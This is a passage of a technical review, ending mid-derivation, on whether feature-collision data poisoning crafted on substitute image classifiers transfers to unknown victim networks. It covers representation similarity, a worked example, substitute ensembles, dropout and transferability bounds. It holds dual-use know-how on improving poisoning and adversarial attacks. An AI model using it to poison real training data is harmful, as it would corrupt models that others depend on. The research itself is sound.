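Bansal and colleagues prefer a functional test, which Lenc and Vedaldi introduced in 2015. It takes the first layers of network B and the last layers of network A, freezes both and joins them with a small trainable layer. If $r$ stands for B's first layers, $A_{>\ell}$ for A's layers after layer $\ell$, and $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of permitted joining layers, the best achievable loss is

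$$\mathcal{L}_\ell(r;A)=\inf_{s\in\mathcal{S}}\;\mathcal{L}\big(A_{>\ell}\circ s\circ r\big).$$

The stitching penalty is this loss minus the loss of the intact network A. In convolutional networks, the joining layer is a linear map that mixes the features at each image position separately. The map has to be simple because a more powerful one could learn the task by itself. As a control, Bansal and colleagues stitched untrained first layers into a trained network, and the penalty was high, especially when the join was at a later layer.

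Stitching trained networks together added little error. On CIFAR-10, networks that differed only in their seed could replace one another's first layers, up to any depth, with at most 3% more error. This held for architectures ranging from small convolutional networks to a vision transformer. Training the two networks on separate sets of images gave a similar result. On ImageNet, a large photo dataset, Bansal and colleagues stitched networks that had learned features without labels into one trained with labels, and error rose by at most 5%. For a comparable pair on CIFAR-10, error rose by at most 3%, while CKA similarity ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer.

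Stitching and CKA can disagree because the joining layer may stretch, mix and discard features. A low penalty means that A's later layers can use B's features after translation, not that distances match. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) extended the method to networks with different architectures. They found that stitches between small ResNets reached high accuracy even when the two layers were far apart, provided that the layer supplying the features came later in its network. They suspect that instead of translating features, the joining layer finds different representations that happen to give similar results.

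The stitching test is weakest at the last feature layer. A trainable linear layer followed by a fixed linear classifier is just another linear classifier, so the penalty will be low whenever B's features separate the classes, whatever else they do. If one matrix turned one network's features into the other's for every input, a near-perfect collision in one would also be close in the other, but low stitching penalties are far from enough to show that such a matrix exists.

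### Are networks becoming more alike?

If feature spaces grow more similar as networks improve, the obstacle for attackers may be temporary. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues for this trend and hypothesises that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging towards a shared statistical model of reality. It proposes three reasons: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to reach the best solution, and deep networks tend towards simple solutions.

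Huh and colleagues mainly measure agreement between two networks by finding the $k$ images closest to a given image in each network, taking the share that appears in both lists, and averaging over all images. Among 78 image models, those that solved more tasks in a standard test suite agreed more with one another, while weak models varied. They also compared image models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. Better language models agreed more with image models, but the highest score was only about 0.16.

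With the usual settings of ten neighbours among 1,024 pairs, a score of 0.16 means that on average 1.6 of the ten neighbours are the same, compared with about 0.1 by chance. The agreement is real but partial, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a major difference.

The hypothesis can also be interpreted in more than one way. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) restates it as convergence to the same representation "up to some transform". A rotation would preserve all distances, but a more flexible transformation might not.

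#### Translation without matching examples

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) defend a stronger version of the hypothesis in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. Their method, vec2vec, learns to translate one model's text embeddings (feature vectors for pieces of text) into another's without seeing the same text in both spaces. It trains small networks to map both sets of vectors into a common space and back. The translated vectors have to be statistically indistinguishable from real ones, translating a vector to the other space and back has to return the original, and relations between pairs of vectors have to stay the same.

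When two models were built on different base networks, their vectors for the same text had a cosine similarity between −0.03 and 0.04 before translation, so they were practically unrelated. After translation, the similarity was between 0.74 and 0.87. The correct vector was the nearest of 8,192 candidates in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the pair of models.

This is striking evidence of shared structure in text models, but the result depends on the inputs. Jha and colleagues trained their translators on questions and answers from Wikipedia, then tested them on medical records. Between the models Granite and GTE, the share of correct nearest neighbours fell from 95% to 8%, while average cosine similarity fell only from 0.87 to 0.85. Average similarity can therefore stay high even when most individual points can no longer be matched correctly. Translation to and from CLIP, which learned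 partly from images, was also much weaker, with 0% to 72% of points matched correctly.

The translator also needs many embeddings from the unknown model, and a poisoner who never sees the victim's features has none. In one test, 81% of matches were correct with 50,000 embeddings, but only 1% were correct with 10,000.

#### Neighbours agree more than distances

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that part of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measure it. CKA is above zero even for two unrelated sets of features, and this baseline grows with the ratio of features to images. Larger networks have more features, so they look more alike. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best score over all pairs of layers, which is higher by chance when there are more pairs.

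Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling the images in one network, so that its rows no longer matched the other's, and recomputing the same best score each time. They counted only the excess over these shuffled scores. Across 204 pairs of language and image models, the correction reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour measure stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are close to each other but not on the distances between them.

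*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes part of this, arguing that the earlier comparison mixed the question of whether agreement is local or global with the question of whether it concerns relations or distances. The researchers connected all the items in each space by the shortest possible tree and counted the links that both trees contain, as a global counterpart to comparing nearest neighbours. On the same 204 pairs, this agreement also generally rose with model size, so convergence on relations is not only local.

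They then required distances to agree as well. Each shared link between items $i$ and $j$ received the weight

$$w_{ij}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{|\log \tilde D_X(i,j)-\log \tilde D_Y(i,j)|}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\tilde D_X$ and $\tilde D_Y$ are the distances in the two models, rescaled to a common range, and a smaller $\tau$ makes the test stricter. With $\tau = 0.1$, for example, a 10% mismatch cuts a link's weight to 0.39. For nearest neighbours, 86% of the original agreement remained at $\tau = 1$, 39% at 0.1 and 6% at 0.01. The figures for the tree were nearly the same.

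Some fall is inevitable, because a stricter test lowers every weight. If the mismatches follow an exponential distribution, the three figures imply that distances between shared neighbours differ by only about 17% on average. You and colleagues put more emphasis on the fact that agreement grows less with model size as the test gets stricter. Larger models may therefore come to agree on which images are similar without agreeing precisely on how similar they are.

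All these pairs combine a language model with an image model, so they are poor evidence of how closely two image classifiers agree. There is also a philosophical dispute over what the similarity means. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings align but calls the Platonic claim unmotivated. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the alignment may be spurious correlation. For attackers, it matters only whether distances agree closely enough on the images they use, not whether networks mirror reality.

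### Similarity on altered images

The results above come from natural images and ordinary text, whereas an attacker designs a poison by searching for pixel changes that give a picture of a ship the features of a frog. The substitute network then represents the image as a frog, though a human still sees a ship. Two networks that represent thousands of natural images similarly can still represent this one differently. That difference would also barely change an average score over 10,000 images.

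Similarity scores depend on the inputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* reports that images from a different data distribution significantly changed both CKA and orthogonal Procrustes. Orthogonal Procrustes rotates one feature space to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance.

Few studies have measured feature similarity on deliberately altered images. *Graph-Based Similarity of Neural Network Representations* (2021) comes closest. It uses adversarial examples for a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and compares VGG networks from different initialisations. Under every attack, similarity fell with depth compared with unaltered images. In the deeper layers, representations were less similar when the attack aimed for a particular wrong class than when it accepted any error. Both findings suggest that similarity on natural images overstates the agreement a poisoner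 can count on, since feature collision works on the deepest feature layer and aims at one particular point. But these adversarial examples were made to change a network's output, not to match another image's features, so they are only a partial stand-in for poisons.

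## Why does a poison that matches its target in one network miss in another?

Let $\phi$ be the substitute model's feature extractor and $\psi$ the victim model's, which stays frozen. The attacker searches for a poison $p$ that makes $\|\phi(p)-\phi(t)\|$ small for a target image $t$, but whether the victim makes the intended error depends on $\psi(p)$ and $\psi(t)$.

The search begins with an ordinary ship photograph, which is far from the frog in both feature spaces. Each step brings the image closer to the frog in the substitute's space, but may move it only slightly or in an unhelpful direction in the victim's. In the dog-and-fish experiment, Shafahi and colleagues stopped the search once the two images were less than 3 units apart in InceptionV3's feature space, a threshold they took from the smallest distance between any two training images. Those 3 units correspond to no particular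 distance in another network. Zhu and colleagues note more generally that a small distance under one extractor does not guarantee a small one under another.

If the pixel changes barely move the poison in the victim's feature space, it still has the features of a ship. Its label is also "ship", so a classifier trained on clean data already gets it right, and training on it is unlikely to move the boundary much. If the changes move the poison part of the way towards the frog, the boundary may shift, but not necessarily far enough for the victim to classify the frog as a ship.

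### How large a gap the attack can tolerate

A residual smaller than the poison's margin guarantees success, but the attack can also succeed without it. The exact condition follows from the victim's ship-versus-frog score, $s(x) = w\cdot\psi(x)+c$. For the frog,

$$s(t) = s(p) - w\cdot\big(\psi(p)-\psi(t)\big),$$

so the victim labels the frog a ship exactly when

$$\frac{w}{\|w\|}\cdot\big(\psi(p)-\psi(t)\big) \;<\; \frac{s(p)}{\|w\|}.$$

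The right-hand side is again the margin, but the left-hand side is only the part of the gap perpendicular to the decision boundary. A gap parallel to the boundary does not weaken the attack, however large it is. A mismatch in a feature therefore matters to the extent that the victim's classifier uses that feature to tell ships from frogs. The attacker cannot check this either, because $w$ depends on a training run that has not happened yet.

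### Which differences between networks can break a collision

Suppose first that the victim's features are a linear map of the substitute's, $\psi(x) = A\phi(x)$ for every image, with $A$ an invertible matrix. Then

$$\psi(p)-\psi(t) = A\big(\phi(p)-\phi(t)\big), \qquad \|\psi(p)-\psi(t)\| \;\le\; \sigma_{\max}(A)\,\|\phi(p)-\phi(t)\|,$$

where $\sigma_{\max}(A)$ is the largest singular value of $A$, the greatest factor by which it stretches any vector. An exact collision in the substitute is therefore exact in the victim too. The frog and the poison get the same score, and the attack succeeds whenever the victim fits the poison's label.

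The residual of a near collision can grow by a factor of up to $\sigma_{\max}$, but this growth matters only relative to other distances. Doubling every feature doubles both the residual and the margin, so the outcome stays the same. Uneven stretching can change the outcome. If $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is the smallest stretch, the residual can grow by a factor of at most $\sigma_{\max}/\sigma_{\min}$ relative to any other distance, such as that between the frog and the original ship photograph. For the matrix that turns features $(u, v)$ into $(u+v, v)$, the two values are 1.62 and 0.62, so the relative growth is at most 2.6. Real feature spaces could be much more uneven, since natural images vary a lot along a few directions of the last layer and little along the rest.

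If a poison exactly matches its target in the substitute's features $\phi$, it also matches in the victim's features $\psi$ whenever $\psi(x) = g(\phi(x))$ for every image $x$, even if the function $g$ is nonlinear. So an exact collision can fail to transfer only if the victim's features depend on something in the image that the substitute's features do not capture. A near collision can also fail if $g$ is very steep near the target's features.

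All this assumes the relation holds for every image. If an experimenter fits the map to ordinary photographs, the residual for a poison could still be any size, because the search selects pixel changes for their unusual effect on the substitute.

### A worked example

Let the substitute have two features, with values (1, 2) for the target image and (1.05, 1.9) for the poison. The residual is

$$\sqrt{0.05^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.11.$$

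The victim computes the same two features and a third one, perhaps the presence of webbed feet. Its value is 4 for the target image and 0.5 for the poison. In the victim's space the residual is

$$\sqrt{0.05^2 + 0.1^2 + 3.5^2} \approx 3.50.$$

We can see how a classifier treats these points by adding one ordinary frog and one ordinary ship to the training set, then training a linear support vector machine for each network. This classifier places its boundary to make the gap between the two classes as wide as possible. In the lower rows of the table, a positive distance means the point is on the ship side of the boundary.

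| | Substitute | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| Target image (frog, not in training set) | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 4) |
| Poison (labelled "ship") | (1.05, 1.9) | (1.05, 1.9, 0.5) |
| Training frog | (0.9, 2.1) | (0.9, 2.1, 4) |
| Training ship | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 0.5) |
| Residual | 0.11 | 3.50 |
| Poison's distance from the boundary, trained without it | −0.96 | +0.91 |
| Poison's distance from the boundary, trained with it (margin) | +0.125 | +1.75 |
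| Target image's distance, trained without the poison | −1.05 | −2.04 |
| Target image's distance, trained with the poison | +0.015 | −1.74 |

In the substitute network, a classifier trained without the poison would label the poison a frog. Training with the poison forces the boundary into the narrow space between it and the training frog. The margin of 0.125 exceeds the residual of 0.11, so the target image ends up just on the ship side.

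In the victim, the poison is on the ship side from the start. Its margin is 14 times as large as in the substitute, which by itself would favour the attack, but the residual is 31 times as large. Training on the poison brings the boundary only slightly closer to the target image, which the victim still classifies as a frog by a wide margin. To succeed, the attacker would have needed to raise the poison's third feature from 0.5 to above 3.91. The substitute has no such feature, so its gradients contain no information about how to do that.

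A small change to the example shows why the exact condition matters. If the third feature is unrelated to the class and the training frog also has the value 0.5, all the training images have the same value for that feature. The boundary then doesn't depend on it, and the target image is again 0.015 on the ship side. The attack succeeds with a residual of 3.50 and a margin of 0.125.

### Do matches carry over between real networks?

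An attacker can easily match features in a network they know. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) made imperceptible changes to one photograph so that its internal features in a network resembled those of a different photograph. Several studies have tested whether such a match holds in another network, but none of them used poisons.

In *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) trained two ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. For each of 1,000 training images, they started from random noise and adjusted it until the first network gave it almost the same features as the original. They then passed the originals and the matched images through the second network and used CKA to measure how similar the two sets of features were. The score would be 1 if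 the second network gave both images in each pair the same features.

| | Two ordinary networks | Two adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| CKA between the networks on ordinary images | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Similarity of matched pairs in the other network | 0.56–0.61 | 0.93–0.94 |
| Networks agree on the class of a matched image | 35–52% | 89–90% |
| Similarity of matched pairs, worst case | 0.06–0.09 | 0.08–0.10 |

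The ranges cover both directions, since either network can be the one the images match. Adversarial training means training a network on images altered to fool it, so that it learns to resist small changes.

The two ordinary networks have a higher CKA on ordinary images than the two adversarially trained ones, yet matches carry over much better between the adversarially trained pair. Nanda and colleagues explain that a similarity score on ordinary images measures only how features vary together, not what happens when someone deliberately changes an image to keep one network's features the same. A CKA of 0.97 is therefore not enough to infer that a collision will transfer.

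The worst-case search looked for images whose features match in one network but are far apart in a second. It succeeded almost completely, so images that match in one network can be almost any distance apart in another. But finding such images requires access to both networks, and a poisoner would not produce them by accident.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, found the same pattern across many architectures. Again starting from noise, they made images that matched photographs in the late layers of an ordinary ResNet-50. When they tested 28 other vision networks on these images, the networks generally failed to classify them correctly. Feather and colleagues conclude that networks have idiosyncratic invariances, meaning that each network's features stay constant under changes that alter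 the features of others. The same thing happens in the worked example, where a difference changes the victim's features but not the substitute's.

These images started as noise and could change by any amount, whereas a poison has to stay close to a photograph of a ship. A poison therefore tends to keep the features of a ship in an unfamiliar network, which could make its match with the target even less likely to carry over.

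*A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) reports the closest test to a poison. Springer and colleagues made small pixel changes to real photographs so that one network's last-layer features matched a chosen target, then measured how far the features of other networks moved toward the same target. Matches made on ordinary networks transferred poorly. Matches made on "slightly robust" networks, trained to resist only very small changes, transferred much better, even to ordinary networks. Springer and colleagues suggest that slightly robust networks rely on features that overlap with those of every other network they tested. The benefit shrinks with too much robustness, probably because the network no longer uses fragile features that ordinary networks still rely on. A poisoner's choice of substitute network could therefore matter a good deal, though these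 results are for test-time images rather than poisoned training data.

Movement in feature space can evidently carry over in part to an unknown network. *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples* describes a test-time attack that moves an image's features at one layer towards those of an image from the wanted class. It beat competition-winning methods by over 30% on measures of targeted success against unknown networks, and its success depended on which layer the attacker chose. However, an adversarial example only has to cross an existing decision boundary, so it may succeed while its features are still far from those of the image it was meant to match.

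### Random rotations are not the cause

Gupta and colleagues prove a theorem that seems to explain the failure more simply. It concerns their pair of equivalent networks, the second of which has features $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and weights $Q^\top w$. An attacker adds a vector $\delta$ directly to the features, without changing the image. The first network's score changes by $w\cdot\delta$, and the second's by

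$$(Q^\top w)\cdot\delta = w\cdot(Q\delta).$$

If $\delta$ may have length at most $\varepsilon$, the most effective choice against the first network is $\delta = \varepsilon w/\|w\|$. The share of the effect that carries over, the transfer ratio, is then

$$R = \frac{w\cdot(Qw)}{\|w\|^2} = \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $Qw$.

Now let $Q$ be a rotation or reflection drawn uniformly at random, and let $H$ be the number of features. $Qw$ then points in a uniformly random direction, so $R$ has the same distribution as one coordinate of a random unit vector in $H$ dimensions. Each direction is as likely as its opposite, which gives $\mathbb{E}[R] = 0$. The squares of the $H$ coordinates sum to 1 and all have the same expected value by symmetry, so

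$$\operatorname{Var}(R) = \mathbb{E}[R^2] = \frac{1}{H}.$$

With 512 features, the standard deviation of $R$ is 0.044. Half the time $R$ is negative, and the perturbation pushes the second network's score the wrong way. Gupta and colleagues also derive the bound

$$\Pr(|R|\ge r) \le 2e^{-(H-1)r^2/2},$$

by which the chance of keeping even a fifth of the effect is below 1 in 13,000. They describe the harm as falling exponentially with the number of features, but this is true only of the chance of strong transfer. The typical size of the effect falls more slowly, as $1/\sqrt{H}$.

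The theorem does not apply directly to poisons, because the attacker changes pixels rather than features. The attacker specifies the poison's destination with an image, the frog, and the victim network computes the features of both images itself. A rotation preserves all distances, so the residual is as large in the victim's feature space as in the substitute's. A feature collision therefore always transfers in this setting, even though a perturbation of the features almost never does.

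The low black-box rates in the 2021 benchmark are therefore evidence that real networks differ by more than a rotation. Gupta and colleagues list this among the limits of their theory.

### Some points are hard to reach even in a known network

An attacker could also aim at chosen coordinates instead of a real image's features. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, tried this with full knowledge of the victim's frozen extractor. Their attack is indiscriminate, meaning it is meant to lower accuracy on all test images rather than change the label of one.

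The attack has three stages. It first picks poorly performing weights for the linear classifier. It then computes a set of feature vectors that would lead training to those weights if added to the training data. Finally, it looks for images with these features, using a method adapted from feature collision that penalizes distance from an ordinary photograph. Lu and colleagues measured the damage after the second stage, as if an attacker could insert feature vectors directly, and again after the third.

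The table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, when the number of poisons is 3% of the number of clean CIFAR-10 training images.

| Frozen extractor | Clean accuracy | Loss from chosen features | Loss from images built to reach them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, pre-trained on CIFAR-10 | 89.7% | 36.6 | 6.3 |
| ResNet-50, pre-trained on ImageNet | 93.0% | 43.0 | 7.2 |
| Vision transformer, pre-trained on ImageNet | 98.9% | 46.5 | 6.3 |
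| CLIP's ResNet-50 image encoder | 92.3% | 43.0 | 7.1 |

For the last three extractors, the final column excludes poisons with abnormally large pixel values. These made up 12% of the poisons for the ImageNet ResNet-50, where the loss was 21.5 points when they were included. Loosening the penalty also helped the attack, raising the loss on the ResNet-18 to 14.4 points, but the images were visibly noisy and their pixel values reached 5.5 times the normal range.

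Lu and colleagues call the difficulty surprising because the chosen features were only slightly outside the ordinary range, and small pixel changes are known to cause large changes in features. But that sensitivity only means that some directions in feature space are easy to move in. A nearby feature vector may still not belong to any image, let alone to one that looks like an ordinary photograph.

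Shafahi and colleagues, by contrast, succeeded every time with pixel changes of at most 2 brightness steps, probably because they aimed for the feature vector of a real photograph, which at least one image was certain to produce. Resolution may also have helped, since they needed fewer steps when the base photograph was larger, and CIFAR-10 pictures measure only 32 by 32 pixels. Under tight pixel limits, then, an attacker may be left with a sizeable residual even in the substitute network.

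## In what sense is the failure a generalisation error, and do more substitute networks reduce it?

Zhu and colleagues attribute failed collisions to "the generalization error". The term usually describes a trained model that does worse on new examples than on those it learned from. Here the attacker trains images instead of a model, and the images do worse on new networks than on the substitute networks used to train them.

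### Networks in the place of training examples

| Training a model | Making poisons |
|---|---|
| Weights that the training adjusts | Pixels that the attacker adjusts |
| Training examples | Substitute networks |
| Test example | Victim network |
| Loss on one example | Distance between poisons and target image in one network's feature space |
| Penalty on large weights | Limit on pixel changes |

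Let $P=(p_1,\dots,p_k)$ be the poisons, $t$ the target image and $\phi$ a feature extractor. For feature collision on several networks at once, Zhu and colleagues use the loss

$$\ell(P;\phi)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{\|\phi(p_j)-\phi(t)\|^2}{\|\phi(t)\|^2}.$$

With $m$ substitutes $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_m$, the attacker looks for the poisons $\hat P$ that minimise the average loss within the pixel limit. What matters to the attacker is the expected loss over the distribution $\mathcal D$ from which the victim comes. The two are

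$$\hat L_m(P)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell(P;\phi_i),\qquad L_{\mathcal D}(P)=\mathbb E_{\phi\sim\mathcal D}\big[\ell(P;\phi)\big],$$

and the generalisation gap is $L_{\mathcal D}(\hat P)-\hat L_m(\hat P)$.

If the attacker fixed the poisons first and then drew the substitutes from $\mathcal D$, the average loss over them would be an unbiased estimate of the expected loss. The average is too low in practice because the attacker chooses the pixels to suit these particular substitutes, so part of the low loss comes from quirks that other networks don't share.

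In the frog-and-ship experiments, the attacker had five colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, which gave $5\times32\times32\times3=15{,}360$ adjustable values. Each could change by up to 25.5 brightness steps. The attacker fitted these values to 18 substitute networks. If the values are parameters and each network is a training example, that is over 850 parameters per example.

That ratio makes overfitting look easier than it is, because a collision has to match every feature of every network. Even if each network had only 512 features, 18 of them would impose 9,216 conditions on a poison with 3,072 pixel values. Zhu and colleagues found that the search then often leaves visible traces of the target image in the poison, such as a fish's tail. This makes sense because a copy of the target would collide with it in every network, but the pixel limit rules out a full copy. An ensemble attack can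 therefore fail because of high loss on the substitutes themselves, as well as because of the generalisation gap.

### Sampling error and shift

The definition above assumes that substitutes and victim come from the same distribution. An attacker who doesn't know the victim has no way to ensure this. If the substitutes come from a distribution $\mathcal S$ and the victim from $\mathcal V$, the expected loss on the victim splits into three parts:

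$$L_{\mathcal V}(\hat P)=\hat L_m(\hat P)+\underbrace{L_{\mathcal S}(\hat P)-\hat L_m(\hat P)}_{\text{sampling error}}+\underbrace{L_{\mathcal V}(\hat P)-L_{\mathcal S}(\hat P)}_{\text{shift}}.$$

Drawing more substitutes from $\mathcal S$ reduces the sampling error but does not remove the shift.

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose one in every 100 possible image alterations is general, meaning that it has a 90% chance of working on each network in the substitutes' family. The other 99 each have a 10% chance. The attacker picks at random among the alterations that work on all the substitutes. On each network in a second family, the general alterations have only a 20% chance of working, and the others still have a 10% chance.

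| Substitutes | Chance that the chosen alteration is general | Success on a new network from the same family | Success on a network from the second family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% | 16.7% | 10.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 46.0% | 14.5% |
| 3 | 88.0% | 80.4% | 18.8% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 89.9% | 20.0% |

The attack succeeds on every substitute in all four rows. Five substitutes remove nearly all the sampling error, but success on the second family cannot exceed 20% however many are used.

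In the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, the grey-box results mainly measure sampling error, because the substitutes include the victims' architectures. A small shift remains, since the substitutes were trained with dropout and the victims without it. The black-box victims also differ from the substitutes in architecture.

The attacker has also sampled less than the number of substitutes suggests. The 18 networks cover only six architectures, so they are closer to six examples than to 18 for predicting how well the attack transfers to a seventh. In the main experiments they were also all trained on the same dataset, so they provide only one example of how features depend on the training images.

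The choice of training images affects transfer. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) used the same 18 substitutes and eight victims. Its attack succeeded over 40% of the time when substitutes and victims had learned from the same images, but only 20–25% when they had no training images in common. The lack of shared images may not account for the whole drop, because those networks also had half as many images to learn from.

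### Ensembles and dropout

Zhu and colleagues expect that poisons made on arbitrarily many networks of the victim's kind would work on the victim too, but they consider large ensembles impractical because they need too much memory. They use dropout to get more variety from the networks they have. In each step of the search, dropout switches off each affected unit with probability $p$ and multiplies the outputs of the remaining units by $1/(1-p)$, which keeps the expected output unchanged. Each step therefore uses a slightly different version of every substitute without requiring more memory. The three substitutes of each architecture had dropout probabilities of 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3, both in training and during the search.

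They illustrate the effect by plotting the loss on substitutes and victims for one target image. Dropout reduced the lowest loss that feature collision could reach on the victims and substantially reduced the victims' loss for Convex Polytope, the attack that surrounds the target image's features with poisons. They report that dropout also improved transfer in their experiments generally.

However, all the versions that dropout creates share one set of trained weights. They help against quirks that depend on a few units, but they add no new architecture or training set. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) reviews Ghost Networks, a method for adversarial examples that varies a network further by also disturbing its skip connections, which carry a signal past one or more layers.

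Dropout makes the loss change randomly from step to step, and Aghakhani and colleagues found that this made their attack harder to optimise. They reduced the noise by averaging each poison's features over several random versions of every network. With three versions, success rose by 8.5 percentage points when the victim updated all its layers. The same averaging did not help the Convex Polytope attack.

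Convex Polytope took 1,002 minutes on a graphics processor to make five poisons for one target image with 18 substitutes. Most of that time went on a calculation specific to the attack. Bullseye Polytope skips this calculation and took 47 minutes, or 88 with three dropout versions per step and 141 with five. Running time is therefore no great obstacle to using 18 substitutes.

Memory need not limit how many substitute networks an attack uses. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) distinguishes the total number of networks from the number used in each step. Only the networks in the current step have to be in memory together, so an attacker can rotate through a large pool, much as ordinary training works through its data in small batches.

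Large ensembles have a different problem. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, found that when a simple method averages the networks' gradients, they cancel more as networks are added, until the search stops making progress. Optimisers that favour directions on which the networks agree avoided this.

### Did the benchmark's ensemble include the victims?

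The benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues has the clearest figures for poisons made on one network and on several. In each cell below, the first number is the success rate on the known ResNet-18, and the second is the average success rate on the two black-box victims, VGG11 and MobileNetV2.

| Attack | 50 poisons | 100 poisons | 250 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision, one substitute | 23% / 7% | 59% / 5% | 93% / 17% |
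| Feature collision, ensemble | 17% / 19.5% | 40% / 33% | 79% / 69% |
| Convex Polytope, one substitute | 24% / 8% | 38% / 2.5% | 49% / 5% |
| Convex Polytope, ensemble | 22% / 22% | 33% / 28% | 47% / 37% |

With 100 poisons, the ensemble reduces feature collision's success rate on the known network from 59% to 40% but raises it on the black-box victims from 5% to 33%. Similarly, a model trained on more examples typically fits each one less closely but does better on new ones.

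This interpretation holds only if the black-box victims were new to the attacker. Schwarzschild and colleagues write that the attacker used "several architectures" but do not list them. The only models their appendix lists as pre-trained on CIFAR-100, like the benchmark's extractors, are ResNet-18, VGG11 and MobileNetV2. An ensemble of several architectures from that list must include at least one of the two black-box architectures. They trained ten networks of each architecture, so the ensemble could have contained either the victims' exact weights or networks that differed from them only in seed.

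The 33% is therefore probably not a pure black-box result. If the ensemble contained all three architectures, we would expect the attack to succeed about equally often on all the victims, and the two numbers in each ensemble cell are fairly close. If the ensemble left out one black-box architecture, the attack may still have transferred well to it. For example, if the included black-box victim failed 40% of the time, like the known ResNet-18, the other must have failed 26% of the time to give an average of 33%.

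Zhu and colleagues tested eight victim networks, two of which had architectures outside the ensemble. Feature collision with all 18 substitutes succeeded at most half the time on each of the eight. The attack used only five poisons, but it could change pixels by up to three times as much as the benchmark allows.

### Up to 64 substitutes for adversarial examples

Researchers have tested larger ensembles on adversarial examples, which are cheaper to evaluate because the victim does not have to train again. Liu and colleagues collected 64 public image classifiers and made adversarial examples on random subsets of 1 to 64 of them. Each example had to make the victim give one chosen wrong label. The seven victims came from architectures outside the collection, including Swin Transformer and ConvNeXt. Over this range, the attack success rate followed

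$$\text{success rate}=\alpha\log m+C,$$

where $m$ is the number of substitutes, and $\alpha$ and $C$ depend on the victim and the wanted label. Each doubling of the ensemble therefore added about the same number of percentage points. The trend cannot continue indefinitely, because success cannot exceed 100%, and results with few substitutes varied a lot with the choice of networks.

This is good evidence that more substitutes can help even when the victim has a new architecture. But it doesn't separate sampling error from shift, because a larger random subset also contains more kinds of network. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) reports a similar trend on a smaller scale. Every attack it compared did better on average against 17 victims as the number of substitutes rose from four to six to eight. Gains can also depend on the victim's type. In *Devling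 into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ensemble attacks did consistently well against convolutional networks, but their results varied more against transformers.

No one seems to have measured a comparable curve for poisons. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) lists poisons that generalise across architectures as a topic for future research.

### A bound on transferability error

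Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, turn the analogy with generalisation into a theorem about adversarial examples. An attacker of this kind wants a high loss, because the loss measures how wrong the victim's answer is. Let $L(x)$ be the expected loss of an altered image $x$ over a distribution of networks, $\hat L_m(x)$ its average over $m$ substitutes, $\hat x$ the permitted image with the highest average, and $x^*$ the permitted image with the highest expected loss. The transferability error is

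$$TE(\hat x)=L(x^*)-L(\hat x).$$

Transferability error differs from the generalisation gap because it compares the attacker's image with the best possible one. An attack can have zero transferability error and still usually fail if no permitted image fools most networks.

To bound the error, add and subtract the average losses:

$$TE(\hat x)=\big[L(x^*)-\hat L_m(x^*)\big]+\big[\hat L_m(x^*)-\hat L_m(\hat x)\big]+\big[\hat L_m(\hat x)-L(\hat x)\big].$$

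The middle bracket cannot be positive, because $\hat x$ has the highest average loss. The error is therefore at most twice the largest difference between $L$ and $\hat L_m$ over all permitted images.

#### Vulnerability and diversity

For the squared loss, Yao and colleagues also split the expected loss in two. If $f(x)$ is a random network's output, $\bar f(x)$ its mean over networks and $y$ the correct answer, then

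$$L(x)=\underbrace{(\bar f(x)-y)^2}_{\text{vulnerability}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}f(x)}_{\text{diversity}}.$$

They infer that an attacker should choose substitutes that are both strong and diverse, although the two aims can conflict.

The advice on diversity is weaker than the formula suggests. Suppose the correct answer is $+1$ and a network is wrong when its output is negative. If every network outputs $-0.5$, the image fools them all and the loss is 2.25. If half output $-2$ and half output $+1$, the mean is still $-0.5$, but the variance adds 2.25 to the loss, doubling it to 4.5. The transferability error is therefore lower, even though the image now fools only half the networks.

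Diversity also had little effect in the experiments. Yao and colleagues trained 54 small networks and used up to 18 of them as substitutes in each attack on a ResNet-18. Success rose with the number of substitutes, but on CIFAR-10 the variance was about 100 times smaller than the vulnerability, so it contributed almost nothing to the loss.

#### The complexity bound

The full bound depends on how freely an attacker can find images that fool some networks and not others. Give each of the $m$ substitutes a random sign $\sigma_i$, either $+1$ or $-1$, and look for the image whose losses best follow the signs, high for plus and low for minus. How well this works on average is the ensemble's Rademacher complexity,

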